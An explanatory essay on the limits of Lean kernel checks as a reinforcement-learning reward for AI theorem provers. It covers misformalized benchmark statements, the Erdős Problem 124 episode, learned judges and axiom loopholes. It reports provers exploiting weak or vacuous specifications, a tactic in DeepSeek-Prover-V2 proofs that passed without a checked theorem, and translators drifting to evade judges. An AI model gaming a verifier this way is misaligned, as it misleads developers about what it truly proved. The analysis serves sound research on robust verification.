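# How a kernel-checked proof can fall short as a reward for training theorem provers

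## What a proof checker certifies and how its verdict becomes a reward

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking every step automatically. Developers of AI theorem provers mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013 and whose current version is Lean 4. The automatic check can also be used to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes proofs, Lean checks them, and a learning algorithm uses Lean's verdict as the reward, making the model more likely to write proofs like those that passed. Provers trained by reinforcement learning have become strong. By Mistral's own figures, reported in The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*, one such model from July 2026 solves every problem in miniF2F, a benchmark ranging from school to olympiad level,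 and 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition.

When Lean accepts a proof, the model has usually proved what its developers wanted proved, and the reward works as long as this holds. The exceptions arise at particular steps between a mathematician's claim and the reward that the learning algorithm receives.

### One small theorem

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean needs it as a formal statement, a proposition in its own language, and a user would supply a proof along with it:

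```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement: if the natural number m is twice some a, and n is twice some b, then m + n is twice some c. The three lines after it are tactics, commands that build a proof. The first two take a and b out of the hypotheses. The last supplies a + b as c and rewrites m + n = 2(a + b) until both sides are identical.

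Lean's elaborator translates this text into terms of a much plainer core language. It expands the notation, fills in what the user left unsaid (for instance, that `+` here means addition of natural numbers) and runs the tactics, producing one term for the statement and another for the proof. In Lean, propositions are types and proofs are terms of those types. *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (2025) briefly explains this idea, known as the Curry–Howard correspondence. The statement about even numbers therefore becomes the type of functions that take m, n and evidence that both are even, and return evidence that their sum is even. The proof term is one such function. It unpacks a and b from the evidence and returns a + b with a derivation of the equation.

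Lean then passes the finished proof term to the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks such terms against the rules of the logic. In the decisive step, according to the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel infers the term's type and requires it to be definitionally equal to the type the user declared, meaning that the two are the same after definitions are unfolded and computations are run. Suppose a faulty tactic had supplied the product ab in place of a + b. The term would then need a derivation of m + n = 2ab but would contain one of m + n = 2(a + b), so the kernel would reject it because the types don't match. If the types match, Lean adds the theorem under its name to the environment, the record of all definitions, theorems and axioms admitted so far, and later proofs can cite it.

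Lean deliberately keeps its kernel small by leaving some of the work to the elaborator. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, the kernel contains no syntactic termination checker and does no unification (solving for the parts that a user left implicit), because the elaborator has already dealt with both. Under this principle, called the de Bruijn criterion, the search for a proof may be complicated and buggy, provided that it ends in a term that a small program can check. The documentation of Rocq, another proof assistant, describes the same separation. Outsiders can also reimplement a small kernel from scratch. Lean (2026) lists nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn alongside the reference kernel in C++, and if two of them give different verdicts on a proof, at least one has a bug.

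Lean's kernel has a good soundness record, though no longer a clean one. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel over Lean 3's whole release history, and that Mario Carneiro proved Lean's logic consistent relative to standard set theory with some very large cardinals added. But Lean 4 is close to a complete rewrite, and on 28 July 2026 its developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious program get a proof of any theorem past the kernel, according to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

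The trusted base is all the software and assumptions that must be right for a proof checker's acceptance to be reliable. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which reports machine-found algebraic structures with Lean proofs attached, counts the kernel, the official statement of the goal and the permitted axioms, but leaves out the elaborator. That is nearly right for the proof, but *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that it holds only for proofs that the user exports and checks separately. Someone who relies on Lean's own run is also trusting the parser and the elaborator. Leaving out the elaborator is less accurate for the statement, because the kernel checks the elaborated statement while people read the source text. In a discussion on the Lean users' forum about how far to trust elaboration, Jakub Nowak asked whether anyone reads the elaborated terms, and Henrik Böving replied that people generally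 do not (Böving and Nowak, 2025). A reader who wants to know what Lean has proved therefore relies on the elaborator too.

### From verdict to reward

Training a prover requires many formal statements. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned language model translated about a million informal problems into Lean for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's olympiad prover. The prover is a policy, written π, which is a probability distribution over the model's possible outputs for a given statement.

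*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) uses a common form of the loop. The model writes a group of complete proofs for one statement. A harness, the software around Lean, assembles a file for each proof, runs Lean on it, reads the output and reports pass or fail to the training process. A proof earns its success reward only if all of it passes. AlphaProof works in smaller steps, where each action is a single tactic and the state includes the current goal, but according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its reward is also 0 or 1.

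The update rule in *Leanabell-Prover*, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each proof with the others in its group. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, write the advantage of the i-th response as

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r holds the rewards of the whole group. The update raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. Say that the model writes eight proofs and two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted proof gets +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58.

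If none of the eight attempts passes, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This is normal on hard theorems. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time, so more than 99% of the computing is spent on groups that don't improve the model.

Training can therefore include an auxiliary reward for something other than acceptance, such as closing subgoals or writing a short proof. If A is the verdict, F the auxiliary quantity and λ its weight, the simplest combined reward is A + λF. Kim and Yun take their extra signal from Lean's error messages. In a proof that fails, each tactic before the first error gets one score, and the tactic with the error and all later tactics get another, because the later ones continue from a broken prefix. In a proof that passes, every tactic scores 1. They turn these scores into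 advantages and add each to the first token of its tactic. A failed attempt whose first error is at line nine therefore gives a different training signal from one whose first error is at line two.

The gains were small. With 64 attempts per problem, the method raised the prover STP-Lean's score from 56.7% to 59.2% on miniF2F, but on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the score went from 19.1% to 19.0%. The extra signal is also less well grounded than the final verdict. Kim and Yun call a tactic without errors a verified step, but this label comes from elaboration, before the kernel has a finished proof to check. They point out that such a step may do nothing to finish the proof, so a model can collect this reward for valid but unhelpful steps. If anything discourages this, it is the final reward, which the model gets when Lean accepts the whole proof.

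### When acceptance implies real success

Two quantities keep the discussion straight. Acceptance, A, is 1 if the whole checking pipeline reports success and 0 otherwise. Real success, T, is 1 if the output proves the intended claim from the permitted axioms and 0 otherwise. Training observes A. The developers want T. Four conditions together guarantee that A = 1 implies T = 1:

1. The formal statement means what its writer intended.
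2. The theorem that Lean checked is that statement.
3. The proof rests only on permitted axioms.
4. The kernel reasons correctly, and the harness reports its verdict faithfully.

If the harness reports faithfully and the kernel is correct, a reported pass means that some theorem has a valid proof. If the proof also uses only permitted axioms and the theorem is the one the developers posed, then the formal statement follows from what they agreed to assume. If the statement also means what they intended, the model has proved the intended claim. If any one of these conditions is missing, a pass does not establish that the model has proved the intended claim, although a particular output may still be fine.

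A small edit to the even-number theorem can change its meaning. If the real numbers replace `Nat` throughout, the text looks almost the same and the kernel will accept a proof of it. But every real number is twice some real number, so the theorem now holds for any m and n and has nothing to do with evenness. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that the verifier check the answer and the human check the question. That is sensible advice for one theorem, but hard to follow for a million machine-translated ones. Even when a single theorem gets wide attention, people can disagree about whether it states the intended problem. OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and it passed Lean and checkers built by members of the community. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians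 were still arguing over whether it answers the original question.

Lean can accept a file without having checked the right theorem, because the model's output is program text that Lean runs, and that text can contain or redefine more than the one proof it was supposed to supply. A proof can also rely on axioms, which are propositions that Lean admits without proof. Developers usually permit the three standard ones (propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound). Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, sorry, adds another axiom, and so does the tactic native_decide, which trusts the result of compiled code. Lean's verdict must also be reported accurately. *Trace-Tree Magmas* counts a status field in a data file as a result only if a matching record from the official Lean environment supports it.

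*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes benchmarks in much the same way. In its pipeline, the kernel checks only one step between the informal problem and the reported score, and the steps before and after it need other kinds of checks.

An output with A = 1 and T = 0 is a false acceptance, and ε(π) is its probability under the policy π. An output with A = 0 and T = 1 is a false rejection, with probability δ(π). Kim and Yun ran Lean with a limit of 15 seconds, so a correct proof that needed 20 would have counted as a failure. The two error rates connect what training measures with what the developers want:

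P(A = 1) = P(T = 1) + ε(π) − δ(π).

Training pushes up the left-hand side. The increase can come from the model proving more theorems, learning to write proofs that compile in time, or false acceptances becoming more common, and the reward does not distinguish between these causes. The value of ε also depends on π, because a checking pipeline's error rate is defined only on the outputs of a particular policy.

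### Why the kernel is still an unusually good judge

The kernel's verdict on the even-number claim covers every pair. A model that learns to program, by contrast, typically gets its reward from unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected answers. Tests of the even-number claim might cover the first million pairs. A false claim whose first exception came later would pass them all, and so would a program that had only stored the expected answers.

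A learned judge, a second model trained to grade the first, can assess things that nobody can write tests for. But its standards are a by-product of its training data, and it may score a fluent wrong argument above a clumsy correct one, whereas fluency has no effect on type checking. A kernel can also contain errors, but it is a short program with published rules, so developers can fix an error and recheck old proofs, using a different kernel if they like. There is no comparable way to recheck a learned judge's scores.

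The case for a proof checker is stronger when proofs are very long. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude and written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too many for a human to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later, after running the checker. Neither a test suite nor a learned judge could have justified that confidence.

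Pesce (2026), in *Defending the Loop*, concludes that formal proof is the only kind of test that an optimizing system cannot pass dishonestly as long as the test's assumptions hold. The claim seems right with that condition. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* goes further and credits kernel checking of AlphaProof's output with "completely eliminating" hallucination. That is fair for the proof of a formal statement, but it does not cover the translation that produced the statement. AlphaProof used a language model for that translation.

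### What optimization does to a rare error

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, calls a proof attempt honest if its goal is to create a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes, and malicious if the code is designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is the right classification for training, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

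An honest user runs into a flaw in the checker only by accident, when a mistake in the proof happens to coincide with it. Even then, the user has some idea of why the theorem should be true and may notice that the proof went through too easily. In training, the same accident earns a reward. GRPO gives the largest advantage to an attempt that is the only success in its group, and such a success is most likely to be false on the hardest theorems. If the earlier group of eight faced a theorem too hard for the model, and one attempt was accepted because of a flaw while the other seven failed, that attempt's advantage would be +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each of the two accepted proofs in the earlier example.

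The error rate at the start of training tells us little about the rate at the end. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model finds a real proof of some theorem once in 100,000 attempts and gets a false acceptance once in 1,000. If training only made the model repeat the outputs that had passed, in the proportions in which they first appeared, about 99% of its output would be false acceptances, and ε(π) would rise from 0.001 to 0.99 without any change to the checker. Real training is messier, because what the model learns on one theorem carries over to others, and that can help real proofs as well as false ones.

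Reinforcement acts only on outputs that the model produces, and a kernel bug that takes an intricate, purpose-built term to trigger may never come up in sampling. "Any" is therefore too strong in Ammanamanchi and colleagues' claim that "RL-trained provers will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward." Their own example is simpler, a tactic that could report success without a properly checked theorem. It appeared in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean forum that December, thought that cases of AI exploiting Lean's quirks had been rare so far but could become more common.

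## Formal statements that do not say what was meant

A prover can earn reward for proving the wrong theorem when a statement in its training set is misformalized, so that it differs in meaning from the informal claim behind it. Lean elaborates the statement, the kernel checks the proof, and the harness reports the verdict, all as designed.

Lean's own conventions cause some of these errors. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of its type, so Lean's mathematical library returns a default value where a textbook would call an expression undefined. In the natural numbers 2 − 3 = 0, and in the real numbers 1/0 = 0. These defaults don't cause contradictions, because the usual laws carry conditions. For example, a user can conclude that x · (1/x) = 1 only by proving that x isn't zero. But the defaults do change which claims are true. The claim "some real number x satisfies 1/x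 = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, but it has a one-line proof in Lean because x = 0 satisfies it.

### Weak, vacuous and false statements

What a misformalized statement does to training depends on which proofs can earn the reward.

Some formal statements are too weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss an exercise that asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p, and a subgroup is normal if conjugation by any element of the group maps it to itself.) A student would factor 312 as 2³ · 3 · 13, use Sylow's theorems to show that the group has only one subgroup of size 13, and conclude that this subgroup is normal. The Lean version only requires p to be a natural number, leaving out that it is prime and divides 312. A prover can therefore choose p =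 1 and avoid using Sylow's theorems or the size of the group, because the only subgroup whose size is a power of 1 is the one containing just the identity, which is normal in every group.

In this case, training rewards the model for proving an easier theorem. The output is a false acceptance (A = 1, T = 0), but the proof is valid and the model may learn some group theory from it. How much this matters depends on how much the formal statement differs from the intended one. Several versions of miniF2F contain a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad that asks for a proof of an inequality and then for the cases of equality. The Lean statement includes only the inequality, but a model that proves it has still done a good part of the problem.

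A statement is vacuous if its hypotheses contradict each other. Problem 48 in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, is about a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The sequence begins 2, 2, 6, 12, and the problem is to prove that n always divides aₙ. This takes some insight. One can show that aₙ counts the binary strings of length n that don't consist of a shorter block repeated, and that each such string has n different rotations. The Lean version imposes the property on every natural number, which in Lean includes 0. Lean's library defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so at n = 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 2⁰ = 1. No sequence satisfies this. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same short argument would prove that n divides aₙ, that it doesn't, or any other conclusion.

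If the hypotheses of a formal statement contradict each other, a model can earn the reward without solving the problem. An early version of a CombiBench problem had this fault. It described the smallest period of an infinite word by requiring that no smaller number be a period, but 0 is trivially a period of every word. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce a model-written proof that derives the contradiction directly and does no combinatorics. A model that collects many such rewards may learn to search the hypotheses for a contradiction before it tries the problem.

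A formal statement can also be false. One example is the problem of finding all positive integers k and n such that 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n². The answer is k = 2 and n = 4, where 49 − 81 = −32 divides 16 + 16 = 32. The Lean version declares k and n as natural numbers and claims that the divisibility holds exactly for this pair. But Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 49 − 81 = 0, which does not divide 32. The statement is therefore false for k = 2 and n = 4, and it has no legitimate proof.

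If the rest of the pipeline is sound, a false statement only wastes computing time, because no attempt to prove it passes. But if there is a fault elsewhere, such as a harness that overlooks a forbidden axiom, an attempt can pass, and one false acceptance in a group of eight gets the advantage of +2.65 worked out earlier. The model may eventually find a real proof of a hard but true theorem, and honest attempts then share the reward, whereas every reward on a false theorem is for a false acceptance. False statements are therefore close to ideal for training the model to exploit any loopholes in the later stages. Developers could plant a few known falsehoods in the training set to detect these loopholes, because any acceptance of one would show that a loophole exists.

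Ammanamanchi and colleagues instead sort defects by how the writer went wrong. They separate specification errors, which omit something, from formalization errors, which misrepresent something, and they hold that an omission typically makes a problem easier. Omitting a condition from the conclusion, as with the prime p, does weaken the theorem, but omitting a hypothesis strengthens it, often so much that it is false. Their audit includes an example from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, a problem that gives 997 points in the plane and asks for a proof that the midpoints between them include at least 1,991 different points. CombiBench's first version omitted the condition that the 997 points are distinct, and if they all coincide there is only one midpoint. The classification helps someone repairing a benchmark decide whether to add a condition or correct one, but it doesn't predict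 what a training run will reward.

Some set-ups also accept disproofs. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of open conjectures about integer sequences, counts a conjecture as resolved if the model proves either the conjecture or its negation. Under such a rule, the item with 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ would no longer encourage cheating, since a valid disproof would earn the reward. But the disproof would rely on the fact that 49 − 81 = 0 in Lean, which has nothing to do with the intended question, so a false statement would, like a weak one, reward a proof that doesn't address that question.

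### What the 2026 audit counted

These examples come from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who wrote automatic checkers in Lean to audit miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. For each division in a statement, a checker tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor isn't zero, and reports a finding if it can't. Square roots, logarithms and subtractions of natural numbers are checked in the same way. Other checkers search for a counterexample to the theorem or try to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses.

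The audit covered 13 released variants of the five benchmarks and produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 have a machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample. Possible division by zero accounts for 1,518 findings and subtraction in the natural numbers for 796. The search for counterexamples refuted 79 statements. ProverBench has 208 of the certificates, largely because its problem files declare axioms, which produced 199 findings.

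These findings do not give an error rate. The variants overlap heavily. Seven of the 13 are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements split differently into training and test sets, so every finding in them counts twice. Most findings are also only warnings. The checkers prove about 60% of the conditions that hold and flag the rest by mistake. When the team labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, 42 pointed to a real problem.

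The raw number of findings is a poor measure of the quality of the statements. Between an early release of one miniF2F version and the current one, certificates fell from 13 to six and counterexamples from five to none, so the statements had improved, but the number of findings rose from 79 to 135. The checkers also miss whole classes of error because they have no access to the informal problem. The Lean statement about groups of order 312 is a true theorem with consistent hypotheses and no suspicious arithmetic, so they would miss its error.

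To see how the defects affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements that their checkers had shown to be unprovable, corrected them by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Twenty problems are too few for the exact numbers to mean much, but with a working pipeline, both provers had to score zero on the originals. For the same reason, Mistral's claim that its prover solves every problem in miniF2F can be true only for a version without false statements. The audit found counterexamples in some versions of miniF2F and none in others.

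Weak statements, by contrast, raise scores. ProofNet# is a version of ProofNet with hand-corrected Lean statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that repairing the weakened statements lowered the pass rates of the provers they tested, though they do not give the rates. They point out that the two effects can partly cancel within one benchmark, so its score can look reasonable but mean little.

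A benchmark score is an average, so an impossible problem can offset one that is too easy. These effects don't cancel in training, because false statements drop out of the signal while weak and vacuous ones stay in and produce more than their share of accepted proofs. If 5% of the statements in a training set are too weak, and provers solve weak statements ten times as often as faithful ones, about a third of accepted proofs will be of weak statements.

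In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models with GRPO to write programs in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver checks code against a specification written alongside it. The specification plays the same role as the formal statement in Lean. On tasks derived from ordinary programming problems, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then found that the models had been exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions, a behaviour the thesis calls specification hacking.

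To fix this, Tan removed underspecified and vulnerable tasks from the training set. In a new training run on the remaining tasks, the model could also see the verifier's feedback and try again, and its pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the two runs differ in their tasks and set-up, comparing their gains doesn't show how much of the first was spurious. But the case does show that models can find weak specifications in an ordinary training run, even when the verifier is correct, and that this may not be visible in the reward curve.

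### Erdős Problem 124

In all the cases so far, the informal problem was clear and the formal version misstated it. The best-known misunderstanding about an AI proof in Lean is harder to classify. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) reported on the Lean users' forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, that Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic, had proved Problem 124 "all by itself".

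The problem starts with a set of whole-number bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of one number per base, where each number has only the digits 0 and 1 when written in its base.

It makes a great difference whether the power d⁰ = 1 is allowed. If it is, the answer is yes, and the proof takes a few lines. Put the powers 1, d, d², … of all the bases into one list in increasing order. Suppose that the entries before some power x add up to S, and that sums of those entries already produce every integer from 0 to S. If x is at most S + 1, then adding x extends this range to S + x without a gap. So it's enough to show that x never exceeds S + 1. For each base d, the powers of d listed before x form a geometric series whose sum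 is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding over all bases gives

S ≥ (x − 1) · Σ 1/(d − 1) ≥ x − 1,

which is what the argument needs.

The harder version allows only the powers from dᵏ upwards, for some k of at least 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor. The powers of d before x now add up to at least (x − dᵏ)/(d − 1), which is a weaker bound than before. The estimate for S therefore falls short by a fixed amount, so the argument fails. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page from its public collection of conjectures in Lean, now lists the two versions separately. It credits the easier one to Boris Alexeev using Aristotle and attributes the harder one to a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li.

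On the day of the announcement, Kevin Buzzard wrote in Nguyễn's thread that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm the statement, and he remarked on how short the proof was. Bloom replied a few hours later that Aristotle had correctly proved a problem that Erdős had asked in at least one source. But he said it was the easier of two versions, and the proof appeared to have no bearing on the version in the original paper. He compared the easier version to a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it before.

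Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as a misformalization, in which Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. Bloom's account is more careful and fits the evidence better. He says Erdős posed the easy version in two problem collections in 1997, so the Lean statement was faithful to a published text. Erdős may have meant the harder version and miswritten it, but Bloom calls this pure speculation. He points out that the 1996 paper doesn't note the easy argument either, which suggests that its four authors overlooked it. In that case Erdős may have meant what he wrote.

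The distinction matters for training because real success, T, depends on the intended claim. The Lean statement matched the English sentence of 1997, so comparing the two would have revealed no error. A reader would have had to know the earlier paper, or wonder why a problem by Erdős had a proof of a few lines, to suspect one. Building the collection had already required this kind of editorial judgement. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each.

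Provers are good at exposing such errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention two more Erdős problems where Alexeev's work with Aristotle exposed a faulty formal statement: the statement of Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis, and that of Problem 480 required the wrong variable to be nonzero. This helps only if somebody reads the proofs. Mathematicians read the proof of Problem 124 within hours because it was news. During training, an unexpectedly short proof of a hard problem counts as just another success unless the developers have arranged for someone to look at it.

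With enough care, the problem seems manageable for a small collection. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an Aristotle proof from January 2026 as the first autonomous AI solution of a recognized Erdős problem with no earlier solution in the literature. *OEIS Open* reports that people reviewed all 44 conjectures resolved by an earlier AI system and found no misformalization. This is more encouraging than the same result from a random sample, since weak statements should be over-represented among those a prover solves. Still, finding none in 44 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and *OEIS Open* says some of its own conjectures are probably misformalized.

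### When a model writes the statement

No one can review a million training statements in this way. Tan recalls that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a recent theorem of Peter Scholze's in Lean, a team of mathematicians needed a month just to translate one statement, that of the key intermediate theorem. Most training problems are far simpler, but there are so many that developers have a language model translate them, a process called autoformalization.

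The obvious way to reward a translator automatically is to check that Lean accepts its statement as well-formed. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which studies how to detect reward hacking from a model's written reasoning, uses such an environment. The model translates about a thousand problems from miniF2F and ProofNet and earns its reward if the result compiles. Before training, the base model already wrote well-formed Lean, but it misformalized a substantial fraction of the problems. It dropped quantifiers, replaced a condition with a concrete instance, or fixed a free symbol at a particular number. The last two errors turn a general claim into a special case, which is usually easier to prove. None of these errors prevents a statement from compiling, and the statement 1 = 1 would also compile.

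Some of Lean's convenience features make compilation an even poorer test. To save users typing, Lean can by default treat an undeclared name in a statement as a new variable and add it silently. If a translating model misspells a variable, the statement may compile with two unrelated variables where the problem had one, and the error surfaces only when someone tries to prove the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching the feature off for machine-translated statements, so that a misspelling causes an error immediately.

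Developers could reward a translation only if a prover can also prove it. This would get rid of most false statements. Among the statements that remain, though, weaker ones generally have easier proofs, so the reward pushes the translator towards them. A trivial statement or one with contradictory hypotheses would easily earn the reward. This can happen without the translator having any notion of cheating, as long as translations with accidental omissions are proved more often than faithful ones.

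Self-play conjecturing, in which one model invents statements and another tries to prove them, has a similar problem. The statements have no informal claim to match, so they are useful only if proving them teaches the prover something. If the conjecturer earns a reward whenever the prover succeeds, it can learn to produce trivial statements. A designer can avoid this by rewarding only statements that the prover proves in some attempts but not all. But a statement with contradictory hypotheses also meets that condition if the prover finds the contradiction only some of the time, so the two models could spend a lot of training on elaborate statements that are vacuously true.

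The problem is plainest when a model writes specifications for programs. A specification has a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which describes what the program must achieve. If the postcondition is always true, every program meets the specification. If the precondition is never true, the specification is vacuous because it makes no promise about any input. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications, using a reward that includes a test-based measure of completeness. It notes that an empty specification that passes the verifier can score higher than a serious attempt that fails, so a model may learn to write empty ones and need many updates to stop. *SpecRL* therefore gives zero reward to specifications of these kinds, and to outputs that add unproved assumptions or alter the program.

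This rule stops the most blatant cases, but a postcondition can still be nearly empty. For a sorting program, it might require the output to be in increasing order but not to contain the same elements as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would then pass. Measuring completeness with tests is a sensible response, because tests can show that a specification permits wrong outputs on known inputs, but it also reintroduces the blind spots of unit tests.

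### How reliable a judge of meaning is

A mathematical statement often gives developers nothing to test, so they have to compare the Lean text with the informal problem. If they already have a Lean statement that they trust, they can ask for a proof that a new version is equivalent to it, and the kernel will check that proof. Proving equivalence takes work, even for a standard definition. ProofNet defined a perfect set by hand because Lean's library didn't yet include the definition, whereas ProofNet# uses the one the library added later. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, a mathematician would move freely between the two, but in Lean someone must first prove them equivalent. Developers can't use this check for a new problem, because they have no trusted Lean version of it.

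Human readers also find it hard to check that a formal statement matches the informal one. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, proposed that the Lean community prepare agreed Lean statements of well-known open problems, and warned that these could also be misformalized. Timothy Chow replied that famous problems are easier to handle than ordinary lemmas in preprints. He thought the average referee would find it very hard to make sure that the Lean version of such a lemma is the same theorem, even with a cooperative author.

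When there are many statements to check, a second language model usually reads the informal and formal versions and judges whether they agree. Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how well this works on 92 problems, chosen because their errors were already known from earlier reports or comparisons between versions. They asked each model a separate yes-or-no question about each of six kinds of error, for a total of 552 questions per model. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning found 91% of the errors (its recall), but only 24% of the errors it reported were real (its precision). Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning had a recall of 87% and a precision of 30%.

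GPT-5.2 answered 54.6% of the questions correctly. Together with its precision and recall, this implies that about 84 of the 552 questions concerned a real error, and that the model wrongly flagged roughly half of the other 468. It is still useful as a first screen before human review, and the audit recommends it for that. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be better.

Accuracy also varied with the kind of error. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, GPT-5.2 reached 0.54 for wrong definitions, 0.48 for missing or incorrect conditions, and only 0.15 for statements whose logical structure misrepresents the problem. This last category includes contradictory hypotheses, which a prover can sometimes expose by deriving the contradiction, so the two methods complement each other to some extent. A prover can prove that a statement is vacuous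 or false, and the kernel can check that proof. No such proof is available for a statement that is merely too weak, because weakness depends on the intended meaning, which is not represented in Lean. Developers must therefore rely on the judge to detect weak statements, which a reward for provability encourages.

Adding such a judge to the reward helps less than its recall suggests. Suppose that a model translates 1,000 problems and makes 200 of the statements too weak, and that the judge works at the rates just derived. It lets through 18 of the weak statements and about 380 of the 800 faithful ones, so the weak share falls from 20% to under 5%. Suppose also that the reward requires a proof, and that the prover succeeds on 80% of the weak statements but only 4% of the faithful ones. About 14 weak statements and 15 faithful ones then earn the reward. Nearly half of the rewarded statements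 are therefore weak, compared with about 83% without the judge, so the judge still helps considerably. The success rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. When the prover succeeds much more often on weak statements, requiring a proof undoes much of the judge's filtering.

That calculation describes the start of training, before the translator has adapted to the judge. The recall of 0.91 was measured on errors by people and models that were not trying to pass a judge. A translator trained against the judge produces more of the errors the judge misses, so recall on its outputs could be much lower. Learned proxies generally have this problem. Proof checking was supposed to make a learned judge unnecessary, but this approach needs one at the earlier stage of translation.

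How developers use the judge therefore matters as much as its accuracy. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* keeps the judge's verdict out of the reward, so the verdict can't push the model towards faithful translations, but it remains a fairly independent measure of how far the model has drifted from them. Tan improved the set of tasks before training the model on it. A judge that filters a fixed set of statements once will still miss some bad ones, but no model is learning to write statements that get past it.

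## Proofs that rest on sorry, added axioms or compiled code

Even if a formal statement means what its writer intended, a model can earn the reward with a proof that assumes something it should have proved. The usual way to do this in Lean is to declare an axiom, which later proofs can cite as if it were a theorem.

The kernel is right to accept such proofs, because it checks each term against an environment that includes any declared axioms. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs some axioms. Of the three standard ones, propext makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, Quot.sound makes related elements equal in a quotient, and Classical.choice picks an element from any type that has one. A mathematician might also declare an assumption they cannot prove, such as the continuum hypothesis, as an axiom and derive consequences from it. The kernel should check those derivations like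 any others. But it cannot distinguish such an axiom from one that states the very theorem a model was supposed to prove, so the harness has to forbid the latter.

In practice, developers list the permitted axioms in a configuration file. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, posted the settings with which the independent checker nanoda rechecks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, every day. The list contained the three standard axioms and a fourth, `Lean.trustCompiler`, whose inclusion Hanson questioned. A separate setting that makes any unlisted axiom a hard error was switched off. Real success, T, requires a proof from the permitted axioms, so the same proof can be a real success under one developer's policy and a false acceptance under another's.

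### How Lean records a missing proof

Lean's placeholder sorry lets people leave gaps in a long proof and fill them later. In the theorem about even numbers, a user could replace the last line with sorry, and Lean would accept the file with a warning. The elaborator turns sorry into a use of sorryAx, an axiom that supplies a term of any type, including a proof of any proposition. The finished proof term therefore has no gap, and the kernel accepts it.

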